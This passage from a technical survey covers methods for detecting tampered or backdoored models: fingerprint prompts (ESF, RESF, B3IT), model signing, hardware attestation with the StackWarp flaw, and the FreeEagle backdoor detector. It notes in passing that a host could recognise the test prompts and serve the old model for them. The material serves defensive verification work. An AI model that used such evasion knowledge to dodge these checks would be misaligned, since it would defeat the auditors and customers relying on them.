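An answer to a 99–1 prompt carries only a twenty-fifth as much information about a small change as an answer to a tied prompt of the same steepness, so the 99–1 prompt has to be five times as steep to match it. J rewards steepness, as SDBF does for image classifiers, but how it weighs steepness against certainty depends on λ, whose value the paper does not give. Chauvin and colleagues later found a way to keep using tied prompts by sampling at a very low temperature, which reduces the noise.

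Optimising prompts for low entropy as well as S improved detection in RESF's own experiments. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B on poisoned data and tested it with one prompt. Prompts optimised only for S detected the change 64.3% of the time, those optimised only for low entropy 42.9%, and those optimised for both 89.4%. For LoRA the rates were 28.6%, 16.1% and 42.3%. This is probably because an intact model with a sharply peaked prediction rarely gives unexpected tokens, so each one is stronger evidence of tampering.

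### Telling tampering from a changed temperature

A host may use a different temperature without changing the weights. RESF records the original model's token probabilities at a temperature near the top of the practical range, 0.7 in the experiments. It then samples up to 100 answers to each prompt from the deployed model and applies two rules to those answers.

Rule E looks for tokens that aren't on the recorded list, which in the experiments contained those with a probability above 1%. If all the unlisted tokens together have probability p_out, the rule reports tampering when one appears within the first

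N = log(1 − α) / log(1 − p_out)

answers, rounded up, where α is the permitted rate of false alarms. With α = 1% and p_out = 0.1%, N is 11. Rounding up can exceed the permitted rate, most noticeably when p_out is large. If p_out is 5%, N becomes 1, and an intact model fails on its first answer 5% of the time. Rounding down would prevent this.

Rule P compares how often the listed tokens appear. A change of temperature raises every probability to the same power β and rescales the results to add up to 1:

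q_i = p_i^β / Σ_j p_j^β

Lowering the temperature makes β greater than 1. This favours the leading tokens but never changes their order. The rule finds the β that best fits the answers, then measures what it can't explain with Pearson's statistic:

χ² = Σ_i (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

In this example, the original has three possible answers, and the verifier collects 100 answers from each deployed model.

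| Answer | Original's probability | Intact model, lower temperature | Altered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | 78 | 80 |
| Sure | 30% | 20 | 5 |
| No | 10% | 2 | 15 |
| Best β | | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| χ² | | less than 0.1 | 32 |

Halving the temperature explains the first set of counts almost perfectly, but no change in temperature explains the second, because "No" is now more common than "Sure". Rule P runs 71 times, once after each answer from the 30th to the 100th, so it divides its permitted false-alarm rate by 71. For an overall rate of 5%, the threshold for three tokens is 14.5, and only the altered model exceeds it.

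The rules produce more false alarms at higher temperatures, because unlisted tokens become more likely. On an intact model, one prompt raised a false alarm 0.03% of the time at a temperature of 0.1, 1.53% at 0.7 and 2.12% at 1.0. Lower temperatures make tampering harder to detect, but five prompts still detected more than 84% of the poisoned models at 0.1.

### What RESF detected

In their main result, Hu and colleagues used five prompts to detect tampering 98.8% of the time in Qwen2.5-0.5B after only ten steps of fine-tuning on poisoned data. With one prompt, the detection rate was 37.65%. They refer to "minimal LoRA fine-tuning" in the abstract, but don't specify in the results section which of three kinds of fine-tuning the 98.8% figure is for. Five prompts can take up to 500 queries, whereas ESF needs only five.

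The two papers used nearly the same five models, so the table compares their main results. It shows the lowest and highest detection rates across those models, in percent, for fine-tuning on clean data and for quantization.

| Alteration | ESF, 1 prompt | ESF, 5 prompts | RESF, 1 prompt | RESF, 5 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights fine-tuned | 72.0–100 | 100 | 75.3–87.7 | 100 |
| Last three layers fine-tuned | 45.6–95.2 | 100 | 50.4–73.4 | 100 |
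| LoRA | 56.2–80.0 | 99.8–100 | 32.0–64.1 | 97.8–100 |
| 8-bit quantization | 43.4–66.2 | 99.2–100 | 37.9–82.3 | 97.0–100 |
| 4-bit quantization | 55.6–81.2 | 99.6–100 | 62.1–86.4 | 100 |

ESF does at least as well in most rows, with far fewer queries. Its advantage depends on knowing that the host samples from a limited number of tokens, whereas RESF partly allows for changes in the host's settings.

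Optimising the prompts improved detection. Using the same two rules, Hu and colleagues detected 89.4% of the models with all their weights poisoned when they used RESF's optimised prompts, and 23.7% when they used prompts that had not been optimised. For poisoned LoRA models, the rates were 42.3% and 14.2%. Checking more than one token of each answer also helped, and with three tokens a single prompt detected the LoRA models 68.9% of the time, but each extra token requires another round of optimisation.

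The false-alarm rates were between 0.24% and 1.52% with one prompt and between 0.01% and 0.54% with five. As with ESF, a rule that reports tampering whenever any prompt raises an alarm would produce more false alarms with five prompts. Requiring several prompts to agree would reduce false alarms but would not easily explain why detection rose from 37.65% to 98.8%. Pooling the evidence from all five before deciding could improve both rates. The paper doesn't specify how it combines the prompts, so a verifier using five would have to choose a rule and measure its false alarms again.

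RESF's prompts are also gibberish, with an average perplexity of 5,729 compared with 22 for ordinary text. Hu and colleagues reduced this to 32 by splitting the 20 tokens into four groups and spacing them through 100 tokens of ordinary text. They say the wrapped prompts remain robust but report no detection rates for them. Making 100 prompts for a model with 7 billion weights took about eight hours on two graphics cards, because the gradient of S involves second derivatives, which ESF avoids.

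### The printed false-alarm bound is wrong

Hu and colleagues justify the entropy penalty with a limit on how often an intact model gives any token other than its most likely one:

Pr(another token) ≤ H / log |V|

A tie between two tokens disproves the formula. The entropy is log 2, or 0.69, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, log |V| is 10.8. The formula therefore gives a limit of 0.064, but the true probability is 0.5.

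For a given entropy, the other tokens are least likely to appear when they share their probability evenly, but the proof supposes that this is when they are most likely to appear. Spreading probability over thousands of tokens adds a lot of entropy, so only a little can be spread before the entropy reaches the given value. Concentrating the probability on one of them adds much less entropy, so that token can be far more likely.

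The correct limit takes two steps. Entropy is the average of −log p(y), and no token has a probability above that of the most likely one, p_max. Every term in the average is therefore at least −log p_max, which gives H ≥ −log p_max, or p_max ≥ e^(−H). Hence

Pr(another token) = 1 − p_max ≤ 1 − e^(−H)

For the two-token tie, this bound gives exactly 0.5. *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (Sason and Verdú, 2017) lists it among known results, along with a second bound, half the entropy in bits, which is tighter when the entropy is below one bit. The table compares all three for prompts with two possible tokens.

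| Leading token's probability | True chance of the other token | Printed bound | 1 − e^(−H) | Half the entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 6.4% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 4.6% | 39% | 36% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 1.8% | 18% | 14% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.5% | 5.4% | 4.0% |

The printed bound is too low in every row, even for the nearly certain prompt. The penalty is still justified after the correction, because lowering H still lowers the limit, but the entropy has to be lower to give the same guarantee. To guarantee that an intact model gives its top token at least 99% of the time, the printed formula allows an entropy of up to 0.108, whereas 1 − e^(−H) allows only 0.010.

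The error does not affect RESF's measured false-alarm rates, because neither of its rules treats every answer other than the top token as tampering. Rule E depends on p_out, and Rule P allows each listed token its expected share of the answers. The error would matter if a verifier used the bound to justify a simpler test that stores one token per prompt and reports any other token as tampering. With a tied prompt, that test would report tampering half the time even if the host were honest.

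## 2026: finding near-tied prompts through the public interface alone

RESF favours prompts with a clear leading answer, partly because ties make an intact model's answers vary. Chauvin and colleagues use near-tied prompts, and allow for this variation by storing a set of answers to each prompt instead of one. Their method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), finds its prompts by sending short inputs to a service and keeping those that get different answers when repeated. The verifier needs no weights, probabilities, training data or trusted copy to build or run the test. The test can therefore reveal only changes made after the verifier's first queries.

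### How a low temperature magnifies a small shift

Suppose that only two tokens have a realistic chance of coming first in the answer to a prompt. If the gap is the leading token's score minus the other's, the leading token comes up with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−gap/T))

At T = 0.01, a change to the weights that moves the gap from 0 to 0.01 raises p from 0.50 to 0.73. If the gap was already 0.1, the same shift raises p only from 0.99995 to 0.99998. The table shows the effect of this shift at three temperatures and roughly how many answers the best possible test would need to detect it 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

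| Temperature | p for a tied prompt, before and after | Answers needed | p for a gap of 0.1, before and after | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500, 0.5025 | 250,000 | 0.5250, 0.5275 | 250,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.500, 0.525 | 2,500 | 0.731, 0.750 | 3,200 |
| 0.01 | 0.500, 0.731 | 25 | 0.99995, 0.99998 | more than 100,000 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 helps with both prompts. Lowering it further to 0.01 helps only with the tied prompt, because the second token almost never appears in answers to the other prompt. By the same formula, a prompt with a gap of 0.1 is most useful at a temperature of about 0.04.

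### The phase transition

Chauvin and colleagues generalise this to any number of tokens. Let h be the direction in which tampering moves the weights, J the slopes of all the token scores with respect to the weights, and p the list of token probabilities. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of one answer is given by

SNR² = (1/T²) hᵀ Jᵀ Σ J h, where Σ = diag(p) − p pᵀ

The signal is the change in the token probabilities, and the noise comes from drawing tokens at random. For a small change of size ε, n answers and a 5% false-alarm rate, even the best test misses the change with probability

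Φ(1.645 − √n · ε · SNR)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. Doubling the SNR therefore lets the verifier manage with a quarter as many answers.

With two tokens, the formula for the SNR reduces to

SNR² = p(1 − p) g²/T²

where g is how fast the gap changes as the weights move. At an exact tie, p(1 − p) stays at 1/4 however low the temperature is, so the ratio grows without limit as T approaches zero. If one token leads, p(1 − p) shrinks roughly as e^(−gap/T), which outpaces the growth of 1/T², so the ratio falls to zero. Chauvin and colleagues call this split a phase transition and prove that it holds for ties between any number of tokens. The exception is tampering that moves all the tied scores by the same amount, which a random change to the weights has no chance of doing exactly.

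SDBF, ESF and RESF need the weights because they search for inputs whose scores respond strongly to tampering. A low temperature magnifies any response a tied prompt has, so the verifier only needs to check whether the prompt is tied, which it can do from the model's answers alone.

### Where the ties come from

If scores could take any value, two would almost never be exactly equal. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the many ties they found to rounding and to variation in the arithmetic. For example, the common 16-bit format bfloat16 represents numbers between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125, so scores of 19.97 and 20.02 both become 20.

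B3IT normally queries at temperature zero, so different answers to the same prompt come from variation in the arithmetic. This noise acts much like a low temperature, though the theorem does not cover it. If the noise gives the gap between the top two tokens a standard deviation of 0.01, shifting the gap by 0.01 changes a prompt's answers from a 50–50 split to 84–16, but has almost no effect on the answers to a prompt with a gap of 0.1.

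Exact ties may also help to explain a result that puzzled Chauvin and colleagues in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*. The number of requests needed to find a border input approached a limit as the temperature approached zero, but for many providers the number at exactly zero differed from that limit. If software always takes the first of two equal scores at temperature zero, it would give the same output every time and hide the tie, whereas just above zero it could give either output. Chauvin and colleagues suspect that providers have special rules for temperature zero but have not confirmed this.

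### Three draws per prompt

The candidates are strings that the model reads as a single token, which keeps the queries cheap. Chauvin and colleagues took them from the vocabularies of 11 tokenizers, which cover 47 models. For models with an unpublished tokenizer, such as Claude, they started with strings that most of the 11 treat as one token. The test then works as follows:

1. Send a candidate prompt three times at the lowest temperature the service accepts, and read the first token of each answer.
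2. Keep the prompt as a border input if the three tokens are not all the same. Otherwise, try another candidate.
3. After finding enough border inputs, usually five, send each one 50 times and store the answers as the reference.
4. To check the model later, send each border input three more times and compare the new answers with the reference.

A prompt whose two answers are equally likely gives the same answer three times in a quarter of cases, so drawing three answers reveals 75% of such prompts. It reveals only 27% of prompts with a 90–10 split, so the search favours evenly split prompts.

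Chauvin and colleagues chose three draws per candidate to minimise the number of queries. Suppose a fraction f of the candidates are two-way ties, and the verifier moves on as soon as two answers differ. Finding one border input then takes an average of 4/f queries with a limit of two draws and 4/f − 2/3 with a limit of three. If f is 1%, the averages are about 400 and 399 queries, compared with 456 for a limit of four. A limit of three therefore saves very few queries over a limit of two, but it uses a third fewer candidates. A limit of four would need fewer queries than a limit of three only if more than three-quarters of the candidates were tied.

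### False alarms from a two-way tie

In its simplest form, B3IT reports a change whenever a token appears in either the reference or the new answers but not in both. For k equally likely tokens, n₁ reference answers and n₂ new ones, the false-alarm rate is at most

k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

With k = 2 and n₁ = 50, the first term is negligible. With three new answers, the second is 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, the same as the chance that three fair coin flips all match. Using several prompts increases the false-alarm rate if a mismatch on any one of them raises an alarm. The table gives the exact false-alarm rates for a reference that contains every tied token.

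| New answers per prompt | One prompt, two tokens tied | One prompt, three tokens tied | Five prompts, two tokens tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 78% | 76% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 38% | 28% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 5.2% | 1.0% |

The rule hardly ever misses tampering that makes the model always choose one of two tied tokens. It would do so only if all 50 reference answers had been that token, which has a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The rule is much worse at detecting a partial shift. If tampering turns a 50–50 prompt into a 73–27 one, three new answers match each other 41% of the time, compared with 25% for the intact model.

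The version that Chauvin and colleagues deployed therefore measures how far the answers have moved. For each prompt it calculates the total variation distance

TV = ½ Σ |share of token i in the reference − share of token i in the new answers|

and averages the result over five prompts. With an even two-token reference, three identical new answers give a distance of 0.5, and a 2–1 split gives 0.17. An intact model averages 0.25, while one that now always gives the same token scores 0.5 every time. Chance alone would produce an average of 0.5 only if all five prompts each gave three identical answers, which happens about once in a thousand checks.

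### Tests on altered open models

Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on nine open models with 0.5 to 9 billion weights. They used the same kinds of alteration as in their work on log-probability tracking, and similar simulated traffic. The mildest alterations were fine-tuning for a single step, removing about one weight in a million, and adding noise with a standard deviation of about a billionth. Among 20,000 candidate prompts per model, they found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs (0.5% to 5.9%).

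For the same number of queries, several prompts worked better than one. Five prompts with ten answers each beat one prompt with 50 answers, probably because an alteration may barely change the gap on a particular prompt.

The main score is the AUC, which they also used for log-probability tracking. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With five prompts and three answers each, B3IT reached 0.90. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. At that cost, the best text-only alternative, Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, reached 0.61. It needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. Log-probability tracking, which uses grey-box access, did slightly better than B3IT.

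After a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT's AUC was still 0.87. With an AUC of 0.9, many individual checks can be wrong, so a verifier has to choose a threshold and repeat tests to confirm alarms. Chauvin and colleagues did not compare B3IT with ESF or RESF.

The method can fail when a model begins every answer with the same token, as OLMo 2 did, because no prompt can then produce a tie for the first token. Reading the second token instead solved the problem at slightly higher cost.

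### Border inputs on commercial services

Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 OpenRouter services, covering 78 models and 34 providers. With 1,000 candidate prompts, they found at least one border input on 73% of the services, and with 2,000 they found one on 76%. Including services that produce an answer only after some reasoning raised the figure to 78%. Between 66% and 69% of services had enough border inputs for the standard test, which uses five.

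These services were among the cheapest for each model or provider, so the figures may not hold for expensive models. An earlier search of 93 services found border inputs on only 53 of them, despite trying up to 5,000 prompts on each. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that search found 50 border inputs on Anthropic's own service and none on Amazon Bedrock in almost 15,000 requests.

Reasoning models are harder to test because the visible answer comes after a long chain of tokens. Chauvin and colleagues first try turning reasoning off. If that fails, they limit its length and read the first word of the reasoning. Neither approach worked for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on Amazon Bedrock, because the service hid the reasoning. These are the two OpenAI models the firm in the earlier example could import to Bedrock, although a service running imported weights may return different information.

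*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) presents Stability Monitor, a test that reads the first token after the reasoning instead. It uses the same prompts for every model, so it needs no search, but each check takes 800 requests compared with B3IT's 15.

### Eight changes in 23 days

Chauvin and colleagues checked the 53 services from their earlier search once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. Eight services met this condition. Hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per service per year, and finding the prompts and collecting the reference cost less than half a cent per service.

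Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the eight changes. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to the larger Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Two more changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on January 23, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud may have done something similar, though this is a guess based on another company's changelog. The other five changes have no public explanation.

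The four-day condition makes false alarms unlikely, but the threshold probably misses many small changes. If the reference for a prompt is a 60–40 split between two tokens, the distance is 0.4 when the altered model always gives the more common token and 0.6 when it always gives the other. The distance for a model that always gives one of its old tokens for each prompt could therefore fall on either side of the 0.5 threshold. The rule is more reliable when new tokens appear, as they would after a switch to another model.

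Single-token prompts repeated at temperature zero look nothing like a customer's messages, so a host that wanted to hide a change could easily recognize them and answer them from the old model. Chauvin and colleagues did not test the method against such a host.

### Ties compared with stable answers

B3IT looks for prompts that RESF's entropy penalty and KBF, the test based on obscure facts, would reject. RESF allows for a changed temperature, whereas B3IT needs the host to apply a very low one, at which tied prompts become far more informative. By the two-token formula, one answer to a tied prompt at T = 0.01 carries about 250,000 times as much information as one answer to an equally steep prompt with token probabilities of 99% and 1% at T = 1. If a host ignored the setting and sampled at T = 1, most of that advantage would disappear.

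KBF relies on stable answers for a different reason. On the questions that Fang and colleagues kept, four commercial models repeated their stored answers 84% to 93% of the time, while other models gave the same answers 44% to 79% of the time. These questions are better for detecting that a reseller is serving a different model, because an honest reseller's hardware or settings rarely change the answers. To detect one step of fine-tuning, a verifier needs prompts whose answers change with much smaller differences, and harmless differences will then cause more alarms.

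### What happens if hosts remove the variation

At temperature zero, the search for border inputs depends on variation in the host's arithmetic, which comes mainly from changes in batch size. Short prompts suit this search because, in the experiments in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), batch size stopped affecting the output for inputs longer than about 4,000 tokens.

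A host can remove this source of variation with batch-invariant software, which does the arithmetic for each request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. Until recently, this made serving much slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, a popular program for serving language models, down from 61.5% in Thinking Machines' version. In January 2026, *LLM-42* (2026) suggested that the slowdown was one reason hosts mostly used such modes for debugging and verification. In one of its tests, a single request that needed a reproducible answer cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%.

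The slowdown from deterministic serving has since fallen sharply. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, kept most of the fast software and fixed only the choices that depend on the batch. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. *DeepSeek-V4* also describes batch-invariant software with minimal overhead. Developers have their own reason to adopt such software, since small differences between serving and training can destabilise reinforcement learning.

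Some services' outputs may already vary too little for the search to work. Chauvin and colleagues found no border inputs in 15,000 requests to DeepSeek's own service for DeepSeek-V3.2, but 60 in 780 requests to the same model on Parasail. Batch-invariant software would explain the difference, although DeepSeek has described using it only for a later model. Atlas Cloud's service for DeepSeek-V3.2 had no border inputs in the earlier search and dozens in the later one, so whether the search works on a service can change over time.

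At temperature zero, a fully deterministic host would give the same answer in all three draws, so the search would find nothing. But the verifier could raise the temperature slightly so that random sampling reveals the ties. SGLang's deterministic mode accepts a seed with each request, which fixes the random draws, and a verifier could vary the seed to get different answers. The results would be free of batch noise, which should make the test more reliable.

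Determinism would also allow a simpler test. If an unaltered model always returns the same text at temperature zero, the verifier can store a few long answers and treat any difference as evidence of a change, as with the image classifiers. A firm that holds the weights could go further by running them with the same software and hardware as the host and comparing the two outputs exactly. However, the host has to control more than the batch to make answers repeatable. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studies how reusing stored work from earlier requests with the same opening text can change the answer, even when the host processes each request alone.

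### A constant model may not be the authentic one

B3IT uses the first model it queries as its reference. It therefore checks whether the model has changed since those first queries, not whether it is the model its maker released. A fingerprint built from an already altered download has the same limitation.

Checking that a model is authentic requires a trusted reference. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* compares resellers with an official service that the auditor assumes is genuine. Fang and colleagues left B3IT out of their experiments because resellers often change the servers behind a model, which makes it hard to collect a stable history. Leshin and colleagues observed the same problem on a direct host, DeepInfra, where nearly every check of Kimi K2 in November 2025 indicated a change, while checks of the service run by the model's maker, Moonshot AI, indicated none.

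Chauvin and colleagues' data suggest that a firm with its own copy of the weights could rarely use border inputs found on that copy to test the host. If an input was a border input on one service, its odds of being one on another service were 2.4 times higher when both offered the same model, compared with 1.07 times higher when they offered different models. If 2% of ordinary prompts were border inputs on the second service, then at 2.4 times the odds, only 4.7% of the first service's border inputs would be tied there as well. Some of these services used different levels of quantization, but differences in hardware and software can also break a tie.

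The same sensitivity makes alarms hard to interpret. When Stability Monitor detected a change at Parasail in December 2025, Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes replacing a model from other changes to a service whose provider still considers the model the same. B3IT reacts to both. After any change, the old prompts may no longer be tied, as Leshin and colleagues point out. The verifier may then have to search again and accept the current model as the new reference.

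A verifier with a trusted copy can reduce this weakness by testing for authenticity on the first day, for example with RESF or Model Equality Testing, and then using B3IT for frequent checks. After an alarm, the verifier can repeat the more expensive authenticity test before accepting a new reference. The guarantee still depends on that test, because a light alteration that it misses on the first day will stay in the reference.

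## Downloaded models with no trusted original

If a company downloads a model that has already been altered and builds a test from it, the company records the altered model's answers as correct. For example, the classifier with two weights answers A if its score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and B if it is negative. If the maker released the weights 3 and −3, but an attacker lowered the first to 2.95 before the download, the company could pick the image (1.00, 0.99), which lies close to the altered model's decision boundary, and store the altered model's answer, B.

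| What the host serves | Weights | Score | Label | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The altered download | 2.95 and −3 | −0.02 | B | Pass |
| The maker's release | 3 and −3 | 0.03 | A | Tampering reported |

More sensitive images would make the problem worse, because the test would compare the deployed model more strictly with the wrong reference. The images of Yin and colleagues therefore need labels from a clean copy, and B3IT also checks only whether a model has changed. The company needs either something from the maker to check its download against, or a way to find signs of harm in the weights.

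### Hashes and signatures

If the maker publishes a cryptographic hash of the weights, the company can check its download without running the model. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. At one gigabyte a second, hashing the 1.4 terabytes of Kimi K3's weights would take about 23 minutes. A hash reveals even a change too small to affect any answer, whereas a fragile input detects a change only with some probability.

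An attacker who can replace the weight files on a download page can usually replace a hash printed beside them too. To guard against this, the maker can digitally sign the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The attacker can calculate a new hash for the altered files but can't sign it. A secure web connection doesn't replace a signature. Sharif notes in a 2026 draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that TLS, the protocol behind these connections, protects a model on its way to the user but not after it arrives. TLS also can't help if the files were already altered on the server.

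The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has developed a common way to sign models. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced the first full version of its software in April 2025. Two months later, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented the format itself. As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, the software hashes every file in the model and writes a manifest, which lists each file's path with its hash. The publisher signs the manifest. A user then checks a download in three steps:

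1. Check that the signature on the manifest belongs to the expected publisher.
2. Hash every downloaded file.
3. Compare each result with the manifest's entry for that path.

The manifest covers more than the weights. If an attacker edits only the tokenizer, so that it maps certain words to different tokens, the tokenizer's hash will no longer match the one in the manifest.

The first step depends on knowing who the publisher is. According to OpenSSF, publishers can sign with a self-signed certificate, an ordinary key pair or Sigstore, and the format is the same in each case. Sigstore is a free service that ties a signature to an account, such as an email address, and records it in a public log. With the other two options, the user has to get the publisher's certificate or public key through a channel the attacker doesn't control.

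NVIDIA is the clearest example of a large publisher using the format. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that it has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Google (2025) planned to extend signing to datasets and to build it into machine-learning frameworks and the upload process of model hubs, the sites where people share models, so that developers would not have to add it themselves. OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), a July interview with Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, reports that the format is now meant to cover datasets and the workflows of AI agents, and that it no longer depends on one tool.

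A signature applies only to the exact files the publisher signed. If a volunteer converts a signed 16-bit model to 4 bits and uploads the result, none of the new weight files will match the publisher's manifest. The volunteer can sign the converted files, but users then have to trust the volunteer as well as the publisher. Users who want the smaller version without trusting the volunteer can download the signed original and convert it themselves.

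### Hardware attestation for hosted models

A customer who reaches a model through an interface has no files to hash, and can't rely on a hash that the host supplies. Hardware attestation moves the measurement into a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the host is not supposed to control. In outline, it works like this:

1. At start-up, the processor hashes the software that it loads into the protected environment. That software hashes the weights as it reads them.
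2. The customer sends a fresh random number, so that the host can't replay an old report.
3. The processor produces a report containing the hashes, the random number and a public key that belongs to the environment. It signs the report with a key that the manufacturer built in.
4. The customer checks the signature, compares the hashes with the expected ones, and uses the public key to set up an encrypted connection to the environment.

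The last step ensures that the answers come from the environment described in the report. The customer also needs the maker's hash of the weights, because without it attestation proves only that the host loaded some particular file. The customer also has to trust the processor's manufacturer and the software that reads the weights.

A processor flaw can undermine hardware-based checks of a model's weights. The German research centre CISPA (2026) describes StackWarp, an attack on virtual machines protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. It works on AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors when two programs can share a core. A malicious host on one half of the core can shift the stack pointer of a protected machine on the other half. The stack pointer is an address that a program uses to keep track of its work. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, who discovered the flaw, used it to recover a private key, log in without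 a password, and gain administrator rights in two ways. None of these demonstrations targeted a language model, but a host with administrator rights could alter the weights in memory after the processor had measured them.

Sharif writes that no system in commercial use signs each output to tie it to a specific model version and its training data. His draft proposes a chain of signed statements, one for each stage from the training data to the answer, with each statement referring to the one before. The draft is an individual's proposal, not an adopted standard.

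A signature proves that the files are the ones the key's owner signed, and attestation proves which weights and software a machine loaded. Neither shows that the released model was sound. If someone poisoned the training data before the maker signed the weights, the backdoored model still has a valid signature and a correct hash. *Signing the Future* notes that people can't simply inspect a model's weights for malware as they can an ordinary software package, because malicious behaviour appears only when the model runs. Researchers have nevertheless looked for traces that a backdoor leaves in the weights.

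### How FreeEagle looks for a backdoor

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed the detector in *FREEEAGLE* for sites that share or sell models. Such a site has the weights of every uploaded model, but often no images to test it with. Suitable images may be hard to collect, for example if the model diagnoses a rare disease. A data-free detector therefore has to work without clean inputs or examples of the trigger.

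Most earlier detectors needed clean images. Neural Cleanse, for instance, uses them to search for a pattern that makes the model put any image into one particular class, and treats an unusually small pattern as a sign of a backdoor. This works poorly if the backdoor is class-specific, meaning that the trigger affects only images from certain source classes, because no single pattern then changes how the model classifies every image. For example, an attacker might want a pair of glasses to unlock a building for one person but not for anyone else who puts them on.

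FreeEagle looks for a side effect of the backdoor. The early layers of a classifier extract features from an image, and the later layers turn those features into class probabilities. To make a trigger work, the later layers have to favour its features over those of the source class. Fu and colleagues argue that this also slightly raises the probability of the attacker's target class when the trigger is absent. The target might get a probability of 0.01 where another wrong class gets 0.00001. The method has five steps:

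1. Cut the network into a feature extractor and a classifier part. Fu and colleagues cut a 16-layer network at its eighth layer and a 50-layer one at its tenth.
2. For each class c, compute a list of numbers r that makes the classifier part as confident as possible in c. This dummy representation takes the place of the features of an ideal image of that class.
3. Send each dummy through the classifier part and record the probabilities in a table, with one row for each dummy and one column for each class that receives probability.
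4. Set the diagonal, where each dummy meets its own class, to zero. Average each column and check whether one class stands out.
5. Compare the result with the value expected for a clean model.

Step 2 starts from random numbers and adjusts them by gradient descent to minimise

CE(M(r), c) + λ‖r‖

M is the classifier part. CE is the cross-entropy, which falls as the probability of class c rises, and the second term keeps the numbers small, with λ = 0.005. The method runs the search twice for each class and averages the results. Searching in the middle of the network is easier than searching for whole images because there are fewer numbers to find. The form of the trigger also matters less there, since the early layers have already turned a sticker or colour filter into features. A traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes needs only 43 averaged dummies to check all 1,806 pairs of source and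 target classes.

Step 4 uses the quartiles of the column averages v:

M_trojaned = (max(v) − Q₃)/(Q₃ − Q₁)

One class with an unusually high average gives a high score. However, some classes receive extra probability for innocent reasons. In a clean CIFAR-10 classifier, the dummy for "dog" gave a noticeable probability to "cat". If a backdoor raises its target class only to about the same level as "cat", neither class stands out, and the score falls below that of a clean model. Step 5 therefore measures the distance from a typical clean score, which Fu and colleagues set at 1.0 for colour images and 1.5 for greyscale ones:

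M′ = |M_trojaned − M_const|

The table gives a worked example for an invented colour classifier with five classes, A to E. For five values, Q₁ and Q₃ are the second and fourth smallest.

| Model | Column averages for A to E, in thousandths | M_trojaned | M′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Strong backdoor with target A | 15, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Weaker backdoor with target D | 1, 2, 3, 5.5, 6 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

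Without the fifth step, the detector would rate the model with the weaker backdoor as safer than the clean model. Fu and colleagues saw the same pattern in real CIFAR-10 classifiers. A clean one scored 0.962, while two with backdoors scored 3.681 and 0.397. The fifth step changes these scores to 0.038, 2.681 and 0.603.

### What FreeEagle detected

Fu and colleagues trained thousands of clean and backdoored classifiers. The triggers included a small patch, a faint pattern blended over the whole image, and a photo filter. The table gives the percentage of backdoored models detected for each of these triggers, in that order. The detector wrongly flagged 1% to 5% of clean models.

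| Dataset | Classes | Trigger works on every class | Trigger works on source classes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 43 | 99 / 99 / 100 | 89 / 76 / 84 |
| ImageNet-R | 20 | 99 / 86 / 99 | 74 / 73 / 78 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 98 / 73 / 85 | 71 / 72 / 74 |
| MNIST | 10 | 97 / 81 / 79 | 78 / 70 / 72 |

Class-specific backdoors were harder to find because their triggers have to override fewer classes and so leave a weaker trace. FreeEagle still did much better on them than Neural Cleanse, which detected at most 33% in any of these tests despite having clean images. An earlier data-free detector, DF-TND, found at most 3% of any kind of backdoor on CIFAR-10. Clean images helped against some simpler attacks. For blended triggers that worked on every class of CIFAR-10, STRIP detected 92% and FreeEagle detected 73%, with the same rate of false alarms. But STRIP checks inputs while a model is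 in use, so it can detect a backdoor only when an input contains the trigger.

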